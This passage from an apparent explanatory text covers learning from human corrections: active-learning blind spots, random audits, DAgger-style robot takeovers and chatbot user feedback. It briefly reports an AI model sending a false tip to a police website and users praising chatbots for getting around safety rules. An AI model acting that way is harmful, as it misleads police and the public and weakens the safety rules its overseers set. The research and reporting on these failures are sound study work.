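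Selection seemed to prevent this kind of collapse when Gemma-2B was trained to give harmless answers. With random pairs, its benchmark scores fell by an average of 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another, while with selected pairs they barely fell. But each average covers only three runs, which varied widely. Selection also protected a Llama model trained for harmlessness with the weakest judge. When the same model was trained on general instructions with that judge, however, the selected pairs, rather than the random ones, led to a large average loss.

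Both studies that fine-tuned language models used automatic judges, which affects whether selection is worth its cost. At a hypothetical price of 4 dollars an hour for the processor, the extra 172 seconds per cycle would cost about 19 cents. If selection does reduce the number of judgements needed, that is a lot to pay to save an AI's judgement but very little to save a doctor's. Human teachers may also find the selected questions harder, because a rule that seeks near-ties removes all the easy comparisons. They may tire or start guessing.

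### Errors the model makes with confidence

Choosing cases by the model's uncertainty misses errors it makes with high confidence. If the refund bot assigns a probability of 0.9 to an answer with the wrong 90-day rule, and the developer sends people only answers below 0.6, nobody will review it. Deferral based on the model's confidence misses the same errors.

More labels don't necessarily help. Dasgupta gives an example in which a model has to place a cut-off on a line, answering "no" to its left and "yes" to its right. From left to right, the cases fall into four groups:

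- 45% of cases, all "no"
- 5%, all "yes"
- 5%, of which the left half are "no" and the right half "yes"
- 45%, all "yes"

A small initial random sample may well come entirely from the two large groups. The model then puts its first cut-off near the middle of the line, among the mixed cases, and selects the cases closest to it for people to label. Each label moves the cut-off slightly, so the next case selected is also a mixed one. The model eventually divides the mixed group perfectly but gets every case in the small "yes" group wrong, an error rate of 5%. A cut-off to the left of both small groups would have had an error rate of 2.5%. The model never finds that cut-off, however many labels it gets, because it is confident in its wrong answers about the small "yes" group and so doesn't select those cases for labelling.

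Dasgupta's remedy is to keep every cut-off that fits the labels so far and ask people about any case on which two of them disagree, which would include the overlooked group. But developers can't keep track of every language model that fits the data, and a committee of four versions trained on similar examples may all confidently make the same mistake.

Labelling only the uncertain cases also skews the training data. Half-used tickets might make up 2% of an airline's claims but 30% of the claims its experts label. A model trained on those labels could treat ordinary claims as complicated. The developer also can't use the labelled cases to estimate how often the model is wrong overall, because the model makes far more errors on them than usual.

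### Random audits

A random audit sends people some cases regardless of the model's confidence, so it can catch errors that a review of only uncertain cases would miss. Suppose a model decides 10,000 cases a day and gets 200 wrong. It marks 1,000 cases as uncertain, and 110 of those are wrong. Reviewers who check only the uncertain cases never see the other 90 errors, which are among the 9,000 cases the model is confident about.

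Now suppose they read 800 of the uncertain cases, picked at random, and 200 random cases from the confident ones.

| | Cases | Reviewed | Errors found | Each reviewed case represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 1,000 | 800 | 88 | 1.25 cases | 110 |
| Confident | 9,000 | 200 | 2 | 45 cases | 90 |

On an average day they find 90 errors, 20 fewer than before, but the airline can now estimate the total number of errors. Using the weights in the fifth column, it estimates 200 errors in 10,000 cases, or 2%, which is correct. Without the weights, the estimate would be 9%, because 90 of the 1,000 reviewed cases were wrong. The developer can use the same weights in training to undo the skew, although one unusual audited case will then count as much as 45 ordinary ones.

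A single day's audit is too small to rely on. After five days the reviewers will have read 1,000 confident cases and found about ten errors, which suggests about 450 confident errors for the week, though with so few found, the true figure could plausibly be between about 220 and 830. Even so, if five of the ten errors involve the 90-day rule, the developer has a good reason to look for more conversations about it. If fixing that rule removed half of the confident errors, the model would make 45 fewer errors a day, which is more than the 20 that the audit leaves unfound.

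Audits are least likely to catch rare errors. If a fault affects one in 10,000 of the cases where the model is confident, an audit of 1,000 of those cases has about a 10% chance of including it. A bank or a hospital may therefore want to audit more heavily where a mistake would do the most harm. It can still estimate the total number of errors if it knows how likely each case was to be picked.

### Teachers who err, refuse or charge

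Most active learning methods assume a single teacher who is always right, always answers, and costs nothing or the same amount every time. In 2008 Donmez and Carbonell proposed proactive learning, which drops all these assumptions. The system chooses a case and a teacher together to get the most value from a limited budget. On several datasets, this usually beat relying on one imperfect teacher.

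In a simplified version, let $a$ be the chance that a teacher answers, $c$ the chance that the answer is right, and $k$ the fee for an answer. Suppose a right label is worth $V$ and a wrong one does as much harm. The expected value of asking is then

$$U = a\,\big[(2c-1)V - k\big].$$

Suppose a support clerk always answers and charges 1 dollar, while a fares specialist answers 60% of the time, charges 10 dollars per answer and is right in 98% of those answers. Suppose also that a wrong label loses as much as a right one gains. On a routine claim, where a right label is worth 4 dollars and the clerk is right 85% of the time, asking the clerk gains 1.80 dollars on average and asking the specialist loses 3.70. On a claim for a half-used ticket, a right label might be worth 40 dollars because the model often gets such claims wrong. If the clerk is right only 55% of the time on these claims, asking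 the clerk gains 3 dollars on average and asking the specialist gains about 17, even counting the times the specialist doesn't answer.

The airline has to estimate these chances, and if it gets them wrong, it can send the hardest claims to the wrong person. It also has to decide when a label is reliable enough to keep. *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning* describes a method that continually estimates which of the labels collected so far are right, and weighs the cost of asking a teacher against the value of a correct label.

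*Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* proposes training a second model to predict where a cheap teacher's labels will differ from an expert's, so that the expert mainly labels those cases. In theory, this second model adds little to the number of labels needed on realistic problems. But the method saves expert labels only if the cheap teacher agrees with the expert on a fair share of the cases near the decision boundary. For example, if an airline uses a clerk as the cheap teacher and the clerk guesses on every borderline claim, the airline will have to pay a specialist to label all of them.

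## Corrections made by taking over control

By taking over a robot's controls, a person can fix an error and produce training data at the same time, whereas labeling a case only tells the model the right answer. Suppose a robot is packing phones and its gripper closes on air beside the charger. An operator takes the controls, picks up the charger and puts it in the box. If the system records the operator's movements, the developer can train the robot to make them in the same situation.

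Takeovers also happen where the robot most needs teaching, because its own mistakes led it there. Recordings of a skilled person doing the whole task contain few such situations.

### Why copying a skilled teacher isn't enough

The simplest way to teach a robot by example is behavioural cloning. A person performs the task many times, often by remote control, and the developer trains a policy to predict the person's action from what the cameras and sensors recorded. If the policy makes a small error, such as letting the gripper drift a centimetre to the left, the cameras show a view that is rare in the recordings. The next action is then more likely to be wrong, and the robot drifts further.

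Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how quickly such errors can build up. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and the policy disagrees with the teacher with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the teacher meets. The expected number of extra mistakes is then at most

$$T^2\epsilon.$$

The policy can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, with a probability of about $\epsilon$ at each step, and that mistake can lead to others, for up to $T$ in total. For some tasks, the number of mistakes grows with the square of $T$.

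With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 100 mistakes, which doesn't rule out getting every step wrong. A policy that never recovers from a slip has a 63% chance of slipping at some point ($1 - 0.99^{100}$), and on average it spends about 37 of the 100 steps off course. If errors didn't compound, the expected number of mistakes would be 1.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

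1. The teacher performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task, and the teacher gives the right action for every situation it reaches.
3. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and returns to step 2.

The policy therefore learns from on-policy data, including the situations that follow its own mistakes. With enough rounds, at least one of the policies makes no more than about

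$$uT\epsilon$$

extra mistakes, plus a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate of the best available policy across all the situations that the successive policies reached. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher acts from then on. If the teacher can put things right at once, $u$ is about 1, and the example gives 1 mistake plus the constant. If recovery costs three steps, it gives 3. But if the robot drops a glass, no teacher can undo it, so $u$ may be close to 100 and the bound is as bad as before.

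$\epsilon$ also means something different in each bound. An error rate of 1% may be harder to reach under DAgger, because the policy must handle a wider range of situations. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks don't have. For modern robots, the proof explains why corrections help but doesn't guarantee a result.

### Who decides when to step in

DAgger needs a teacher to supply the right action at every step, even while the policy is in control. A program can do this, as a planner did when Ross and colleagues trained a policy to play Super Mario Bros. People find it much harder. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that people steer by feeling how the vehicle responds. In some versions of DAgger the teacher's steering has no effect, and in others control switches at random between the teacher and the policy, which feels like a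 delay in the controls. People then overcorrect, and the policy learns from the overcorrections.

In Kelly and colleagues' human-gated version of DAgger, the policy drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes full control, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the person's actions during the takeover become training data. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with parked cars to avoid, both in simulation and with a real car driving among simulated obstacles. All the policies started from 10,000 of the driver's actions, and each method then collected at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated policy learned faster than the others to stay on the road and avoid collisions. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had control more of the time.

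Human gating requires someone who can spot danger and react quickly, so it doesn't suit every task. It also requires constant watching. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that this effectively limits one expert to one robot. As Bainbridge warned, the expert's attention is likely to fade as the policy improves.

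In robot-gated methods, software decides when to call the person. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) describes a system that calls for help when a situation looks unfamiliar or risky. Huang and colleagues' robots push plugs into sockets. They predict the force their sensors should measure and call a person when the measured force differs too much from the prediction.

| Method | Who decides when the person acts | What the person has to do | Main weakness |
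|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Nobody, since every step needs an answer | Give the right action throughout, often without control | People give worse answers when they can't feel the effect |
| Human-gated | The person | Watch one robot constantly and react fast | Attention fades, and each robot needs its own watcher |
| Robot-gated | Software | Come when called | The software can miss failures or interrupt runs that are going well |

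Gates that rely on the policy's own uncertainty miss its confident errors, just as active learning can. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses the robot's progress instead. A separate model estimates how much of the task is done, from 0 to 1, based on the video and the instruction. The system calls a person when the last 75 estimates fall almost steadily, by at least 0.05, as when the robot drops something. It also calls a person when the last 225 estimates show no upward trend, as when the robot keeps missing the same grasp.

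Li and colleagues chose these settings in simulation and used them unchanged on a real robot arm. They compared the method with ThriftyDAgger and with Diff-DAgger, which measures the policy's uncertainty. Each method had a fixed amount of human correction in each of two rounds, so the methods differed in when people gave corrections. The table shows how often the robot then succeeded without help, in 20 runs per task.

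| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack one block on another | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Take two objects out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Successes in all 80 runs | 39 | 51 | 42 | 44 |

Each run counts for 5 percentage points, so ThriftyDAgger led by only one run on the bread task. Even the overall gap between 51 and 44 successes could be due to chance. The stronger evidence for Reward-DAgger is that it rarely interrupted runs that were going well, while the older methods often did.

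Li and colleagues also measured the return on human effort, which is the success rate of robot and person together, divided by one plus the share of runs in which the person steps in. A team that always succeeds scores 0.67 if the robot calls for help in half its runs and 0.5 if it calls in all of them. After the second round, Reward-DAgger had the highest score on three tasks and scored slightly below Diff-DAgger on the fourth (0.769 against 0.773). But for these scores, a person only judged whether the situation was still recoverable when the robot called for help.

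The method's main limitation is that it triggers a request for help only after something has visibly gone wrong, and the robot can repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before that happens. This delay is acceptable when the robot is handling a marker and a cup, but not when it could injure someone.

### When did the error begin?

A takeover is good evidence that the operator expected the robot to fail, but it doesn't identify the action that caused the problem. Suppose a robot grips a plug crookedly at second 10, the plug jams against the socket at second 13, and the operator takes over at second 14. Training that penalises only the last action before the takeover will discourage the robot from pushing the plug in, even though the crooked grip caused the jam.

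Researchers have interpreted takeovers in several ways. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RLIF that treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so the operator's own actions don't need to be particularly good. Another system, Sirius, copies the operator's actions and also treats takeovers as evidence of how much the person trusts the robot, which it uses to weight the recorded actions. Neither interpretation shows when the error that led to the takeover began.

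Copying the operator's actions causes a different problem if the takeover comes late. The recording then begins with the operator backing the robot away from the mistake, and the robot may learn to back away even when it has made no mistake. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, counted these needless recoveries in successful runs. Policies trained on corrections that began before the error made about a tenth as many.

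One remedy is to rewind the robot before the operator takes over. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, worked with a two-armed robot whose hands have 20 joints each. The system stores the last five seconds of the robot's movements. When the operator sees a failure coming, they choose a moment from those five seconds, and the robot returns to its position at that moment. The operator then matches their hand to the robot's, using a display that shows both, and takes over. For the next two seconds the system blends the robot's last command into the operator's, so the fingers don't jump.

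The policy for passing a marker from one hand to the other succeeded in 10% of trials after 200 demonstrations. After 50 corrections it succeeded in 65%, and after another 50 in 70%. On all four tasks where the researchers could use corrections, corrections helped more than the same number of extra demonstrations. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of rewinding from the effect of correcting. Rewinding also restores only the robot, not the objects around it. The researchers couldn't use it for turning a marker within one hand, because the marker wouldn't return to its earlier position between the fingers.

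Jiang and colleagues tried to get the operator to intervene earlier. A headset shows the operator the robot's planned movement for the next second and a half, drawn in the room, and the operator takes over if the plan looks wrong. A policy trained simply to copy these early corrections did better than one trained to copy late corrections on two tasks, the same on one and worse on another.

Early corrections helped more when the researchers also trained on the plans that the operator had overruled. The policy keeps planning during a takeover, so the system can pair each overruled plan with what the operator did from the same position. Each pair is a preference comparison, and training on it uses the same kind of loss as RLHF. With the same corrections, success rose from 40% to 68% at folding a towel and from 28% to 52% at putting a carrot in a pot and closing the lid. Success at the other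 two tasks changed little.

However, the method's success rate fell to between 0% and 20% on the four tasks when the researchers mixed early and late corrections, while plain copying did better with the mixture than with either kind alone. Recoveries are evidently worth learning when the robot has actually made a mistake.

### From correcting actions to marking results

Corrections take a lot of an operator's time. Zhu and colleagues estimate that 100 demonstrations take 2.0 hours of work and 100 corrections take 3.9, because the operator has to watch as well as act. If the operator only resets the scene and marks each run as a success or a failure, 100 runs take 1.2 hours. They used these marks for reinforcement learning on the two tasks that imitation hadn't solved. In tests of 20 trials each, the success rate for passing the marker rose from 70% to 100% after 150 runs, and the rate for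 turning it rose from 50% to 100% after 100 runs.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, tried a similar change on a much larger scale, with up to 96 two-armed robots sharing one policy for each task. They first trained the policy on demonstrations and then on human takeovers, leaving out the first moments of each takeover, when operators hesitate or make abrupt adjustments. After that, the robots worked alone, with no more human demonstrations or corrections, and the policy learned to copy their successful runs.

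The system used failed runs to choose which parts of the successful runs to train on most. When a run failed, it took a clip of about three seconds from shortly before the end and searched the successful runs for similar moments. It then used those moments more often in training. For instance, if robots kept failing to stand the charger upright, the policy would train more on runs in which a robot had managed it.

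| Stage of training | Average success on five tasks | Success at packing a phone |
|---|---|---|
| After human takeovers | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| After learning from the robots' own runs | 97.3% | 98.3% |

After demonstrations alone, the average success rate had been 36.3%. Yu and colleagues tested each policy in 120 trials on two robots that had not supplied any training data. In the phone-packing task, a robot places five items in a box and closes it, which takes two to three minutes. Successful trials on this task rose from 95 to 118. Final success rates on the five tasks ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%. Only phone packing used all 96 robots, while the other tasks used 16 or 32. Flower arranging had little room to improve because takeovers had already raised its success rate to 98.3%.

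People who operated the robots remotely succeeded in about 81% of trials on average, much the same as the policy trained on takeovers. This suggests that the last stage helped partly because the policy copied only successful runs. A policy that copies people also copies their failures and clumsy moments unless someone filters them out. The 81% figure is a poor measure of how reliable people are in general, since they would surely pack a phone more reliably by hand.

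Copying successes could also make the policy worse. With 16 robots, the success rate on phone packing reached 86.7%, but without the search for moments similar to failures it fell to 64.2%, well below its starting rate. With eight robots, even the full method lowered success on phone packing and on assembling a stool, perhaps because so few robots produced too little variety in their successes. As the researchers added robots, the benefit of human corrections levelled off on two tasks and declined on a third. They suggest the operators may not have been able to watch and correct so many robots.

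### How long the robot needs a teacher of actions

These results suggest that people need to show a robot what to do until it succeeds fairly often by itself, since it can't copy its own successes until it has some. Zhu and colleagues found that learning from marked results helped little when the policy succeeded in fewer than about 20% of trials, but helped consistently above about 50%. They don't claim that these thresholds hold for other tasks. In the fleet study, the task with the lowest starting success rate was charging a phone, which rose from 60% to 97.5%.

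It remains unclear whether takeovers were necessary, because Yu and colleagues didn't try going straight from demonstrations to the robots' own runs. Their method beat two others that had the same starting point but kept using human corrections, by about 12 percentage points on average. But one of those methods learned on a single robot and the other updated its policy only once, so the comparison doesn't show that further corrections were useless. Each policy learned one task on one type of robot. A new phone or a differently shaped box might lower the success rate enough to require new demonstrations.

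Software can also do some of the correcting. Lin and colleagues trained a program to choose among letting the policy act, steering the robot back towards a recorded demonstration, and running a prepared plan for the task. On five tasks, humans intervened at an average rate of 0.77% during training, compared with 54.03% for a method that relied on an operator, and the final success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67%. A person still stood by to stop anything unsafe, and people had recorded the demonstrations and set up the plans beforehand.

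In the fleet study, operators no longer needed to steer the robots, but they still marked results, reset scenes, watched for danger and repaired robots. On one day of training, the 96 robots completed 9,834 runs, or about 24 a minute outside the lunch break. If marking a result and resetting the table took half a minute per run, that work alone would keep 12 people constantly busy.

The people who marked results were still teaching the policy, because their marks determined which runs it would copy. They worked from detailed criteria. In flower arranging, for example, a run failed if the robot moved the vase by more than two centimetres. But a mark of success applies to the whole run, including any behaviour the criteria don't cover. If a robot scratches a phone while packing it and the operator marks the run as a success, the policy will learn from the movement that made the scratch.

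## What people notice and report

An operator who marks a robot's run as a success can see whether the charger is in the box. People who use a chatbot or an AI agent often see much less of its work. This affects the first two conditions for a sound correction, which are that someone notices the error and accurately reports what was wrong.

Some errors reach people who can't tell that a model made them. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the case in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip had been labeled as spam. A spam label may keep a false tip from wasting a detective's time, but the developer doesn't learn from it that its model is sending false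 tips.

### A model that learned from politeness

Even when users react, a model can learn the wrong thing from them. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this over much longer periods than most feedback studies. A small language model attempted 30 tasks a day. After each attempt, a simulated user reacted and a judge decided whether the model should learn from the attempt. Each night, the program trained a small set of added weights on the accepted attempts, and the model used the updated weights the next day. Kongsilp completed 127 runs, which he calls lives, some of them lasting a year.

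Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model had to find and buy a product that matched a request. Regular exams scored it from 0 to 100 on 50 requests it never trained on. The first experiment compared five ways of choosing the lessons, with five lives for each, though one of the self-judging lives crashed.

| Who or what chose the lessons | Average score on day 14 |
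|---|---|
| The true outcome of each purchase | 63 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model, reviewing its own attempt | 27 |
| The model, also told the user's reaction | 23 |
| Nothing, since the model never trained | 14 |

The models that judged themselves did well at first, averaging 55 after a week, but then lost most of what they had gained, and more time didn't help. In a separate test, models that judged themselves and also received the user's reaction averaged 5 after a year, while one that learned from the true outcome scored 61.

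A deployed model rarely has access to the true outcome, so Kongsilp trained a second small model to evaluate the shopping model's attempts from users' reactions. Its input was the request and what the user did and said next, but not the attempt itself. The second model stayed fixed, so the shopping model couldn't influence it.

The second version of this reader scored the reactions of simulated shoppers who behaved more like people. Some complained, some left without a word, and some gave up politely. One asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under 60 dollars. The model bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this reaction its top score, so the failed attempt became a training example.

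In three of the five lives, the model learned from one to three such give-ups on the first night. It scored between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, while in the other two lives it reached 55 and 57. Models learned little in this shop beyond finishing a purchase. Before training, the model bought something in 19% of exam tasks, but the collapsed models had learned to stop buying and made a purchase in only 4%.

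The collapse was quick partly because there were few lessons. A life that used the reader had at most six lessons on its first night, so one failure could make up most of the training. A company that trains on thousands of reactions at once would probably not lose a skill overnight, but a larger sample won't remove the bias if many of its users are polite about failures.

Kongsilp's third version of the reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and ignored the reaction if not. On recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. But its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the give-ups that had caused the collapse, so this was not an independent test.

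Four of the five lives with the new reader scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached by lives using the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. By day 60 the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 for lives using the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether learning from so few attempts caused the decline.

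### Thanks from people who can't see the result

The shoppers in WebShop knew whether they had received the right product. In τ²-bench, a simulated test of customer service, the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customers never see. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights and thanked it at the end of the conversation, although it hadn't completed the task.

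The third reader interpreted these customers correctly, since their thanks were clear and apparently sincere. But 355 of the 444 conversations it accepted as lessons (80%) were failures. A better reader could not have solved this problem, because the customers did not know the conversations had failed, so nothing they wrote could have shown it.

The larger of Kongsilp's two models, with 1.7 billion weights, went from completing 23% of the exam tasks to 4% after 30 days of learning from customers' thanks. When it learned from the true outcome instead, it fell only to 13%. That decline may have occurred because about three-quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, while the exam also covered shopping and phone plans. On the airline tasks, the model ended at 35% with the true outcome and 2% with thanks. The smaller model, with 0.6 billion weights, fell from 21% to 15% with thanks and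 to 13% with the true outcome, so learning from thanks did not always do more harm than learning from the true outcome.

How misleading thanks are depends on how often the model succeeds. Let $s$ be its success rate, $t$ the chance that a user gives thanks after a success, and $f$ the chance that a user gives thanks after a failure. The share of failures among the thanked cases is then

$$\frac{(1-s)f}{st+(1-s)f}.$$

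Suppose users thank the model for 90% of its successes and 50% of its failures.

| Success rate | Thanked successes in 100 cases | Thanked failures in 100 cases | Share of thanked cases that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54 | 20 | 27% |
| 20% | 18 | 40 | 69% |
| 10% | 9 | 45 | 83% |

The users are equally polite in each row, but their thanks mislead a weak model much more than a strong one. If a model gets worse by learning from thanked failures, failures will also make up a larger share of the thanks it receives the next day. Getting users to thank good work more often would barely help. But if users could check the result and thanked only 5% of failures, the share of thanks that go to failures would drop from 69% to 18% at a success rate of 20%.

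Thanks were even less informative in Kongsilp's customer-service test. When the larger model learned from the true outcome, it succeeded in about 5.3 of 30 conversations a day, or 18%. About 82% of conversations chosen at random would therefore have been failures, only slightly more than the 80% among those the reader accepted.

Kongsilp also compared 97 of the WebShop lives over their first 14 days. Lives with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores, with a rank correlation of -0.81 (-1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Kongsilp acknowledges that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures to learn from. The correlation weakens to -0.61 without the lives that used the true outcome, which had no failed lessons and uniformly high scores.

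The first night is better evidence, because all the lives started at about the same level. Of the 20 WebShop lives that used a reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it never found anything to learn from.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shoppers. Real customers may be more or less polite. Larger models may judge their own work better than models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights. The experiments show how learning from reactions can fail, but not how often it fails in commercial products.

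### Encouragement, guidance and complaints

Real people's praise can mislead for other reasons too. In the cake-baking robot experiment that Amershi and colleagues describe, people used rewards to point out objects the robot should use next. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) reports that 15 of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, which made sense only as a hint. On average, 69.8% of rewards were positive, and most people gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly.

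Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have stopped criticising it because it didn't visibly react. People also gave more feedback as training went on, apparently because they could see that it was working, although the algorithm would have benefited more from early rewards.

In 2008 Thomaz and Breazeal published a longer article with further experiments, which MacQuarrie (2012) summarises. Two changes improved the teaching without asking people to teach differently. When people had a separate way to give guidance, the robot needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task. It also learned faster, and its users felt less ignored, when it could respond to criticism by undoing its last action.

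Users of chatbots complain much more often than they praise, and some of their praise rewards bad behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined two large collections of real conversations. In one, where people came to test and compare models, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and the praise encouraged the model to continue with a harmful task.

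Complaints seem more useful, since users can explain what to change. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, sometimes showing it the complaint and sometimes only the original request. They trained two models, each with 7 billion weights, on the rewrites. The complaints improved results on a benchmark of short questions in three of four comparisons, but worsened them on longer, more complex questions in all four, in one case lowering the score from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that models trained to infer unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

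In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the problem lies in how researchers measure the benefit of feedback. They had a model introduce an error into each of a set of good answers, for example by reversing cause and effect or removing an important detail. Other models then tried to improve the answers with or without feedback. In a second test, they used complaints from real conversations.

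| Model and data | Errors fixed without feedback | Errors fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Larger model, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Smaller model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |
| Larger model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |

An AI judge often did not prefer these improved answers. In real conversations where only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, the judge preferred that answer in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

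This may explain some of the poor results that Liu and colleagues found, since they also relied on automatic judges. But an AI judge also scored the benchmark where complaints had helped. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used another AI check to decide whether an answer had fixed the problem, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with human labels.

In the test with planted errors, the feedback came from a model that had exact information about the errors, so the test shows that accurate reports help but doesn't measure how accurate users' reports are. Many accurate reports also describe only what one user wants. When a model judged which real complaints should affect the answer for everyone who asked the same question, it chose only 47.9%.

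### Who speaks and who stays silent

Most users give no explicit feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. When the researchers had a language model judge the tone of the developers' messages, about 8% of turns contained a positive or negative reaction, and negative reactions outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one.

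Estimates of how often chatbot users give feedback vary widely, depending on what researchers count as feedback. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found feedback in fewer than 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Liu and colleagues found it in more than half of users' later messages in long conversations, but they counted requests such as one to label the axis of a graph. A developer who needs evidence of factual errors will find much less of it than the higher figure suggests.

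The people who give feedback may also differ from those who don't. *Constraining Participation*, a 2024 study of ChatGPT's feedback features, suggests that they may appeal more to frequent users and to people who know about AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses rated conversations with Claude, warns that people may mostly rate answers that were especially good or bad. Dissatisfied users may also leave, and the company can then learn nothing more from their reactions. At Google, developers who stopped using the assistant had tended to write more negative messages, although the correlation was weak.

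Suppose an airline's chatbot answers one question from each of 10,000 customers. The 1,000 frequent flyers rate 10% of their answers and the other 9,000 customers rate 1%, so the airline gets 100 ratings from frequent flyers and 90 from everyone else. If the bot is wrong for 5% of frequent flyers and 20% of everyone else, and every rating is accurate, the ratings will show about 23 errors in 190, or 12%, while the true error rate is 18.5%.

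The airline can correct for this if it knows which group each rating came from. It would count each frequent flyer's rating as representing 10 customers and each other rating as representing 100, much as weighting corrects the results of a random audit. But this assumes that customers who gave ratings had the same experience as similar customers who didn't. Customers who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain, so weighting the complaints can't show how many such customers there are.

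### What a feedback form can ask

A feedback form can make it easier for people to give accurate reports. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) looked at 40 products with AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. The researchers, some of whom work at eBay, asked 24 eBay employees to evaluate existing tools, then tested their own design with 13 eBay users.

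The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons were familiar and easy to find, and participants readily used them for unhelpful answers. But when the problem seemed serious, such as a potentially harmful answer, some looked for another way to report it because they thought the buttons were only for voting. A company that counts thumbs-down clicks could miss some of the worst errors that users noticed and wanted to report.

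Participants also disagreed about what they were rating. When an answer included both text and a list of products, some thought the buttons below it were for rating the products, some thought they were for everything shown, and some thought they were for the whole feature. A developer who trained a model on those clicks might teach it to avoid good text because the products were wrong.

Most participants liked having a list of common problems to choose from, along with space to write. The list made it easier to respond, and some thought it would help the company send the report to the right team. But many of the existing forms had no option for biased or offensive content, or placed it behind another menu. Some participants thought that a box labelled "Do you have any other feedback?" was only for problems missing from the list, so they might not have used it to explain the problem they had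 selected. The study had only 13 participants, so it can't measure how common such misunderstandings are.

Asking for more detail doesn't always produce better feedback. In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) had people check AI-written descriptions of up to 100 short videos. Each of the 136 participants in the final analysis used one of four methods: answering yes or no, marking the wrong words, correcting them, or writing free text. Free text contained the most useful information at first, but by the last quarter of a session of at most 30 minutes, its quality had fallen below that of marking or correcting words.

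The researchers then used the feedback to train two models to recognise wrong descriptions. One model was right 40% of the time without feedback, 80% with yes-or-no answers and 90% with free text. The test used only ten videos, so the gap between 80% and 90% means little, but the yes-or-no answers were probably worth collecting. A company could ask everyone for a yes-or-no answer and a smaller number of people for an explanation.

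A chatbot can also help its users write better feedback. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users and identified four barriers, including poor shared understanding with the chatbot and difficulty checking its answers. They then built a version of ChatGPT with six features designed to lower these barriers. In a test with 20 people, users gave more and better feedback than with the ordinary version.

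For the refund bot, a form could ask which part of the answer was wrong and how the customer knows. "The refund desk rejected my claim" is much stronger evidence than "that seems unfair". Customers like Moffatt learn only after the chat that the answer was wrong, so the airline could ask customers after it had processed their claims, or look for answers that preceded a rejected claim. Kongsilp proposes learning from later events such as returned products and cancelled bookings, which politeness doesn't distort. These signals arrive late and can have causes other than a wrong answer, but they may reveal errors that a user couldn't see at the time.

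### Work that people can't check

Some answers are hard to judge even with a good feedback form. A patient may be unable to tell whether medical advice is sound, and a programmer may accept code with a security flaw that takes an expert to find. Nam and colleagues point out that users can be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand and satisfied with a plausible one that is subtly wrong.

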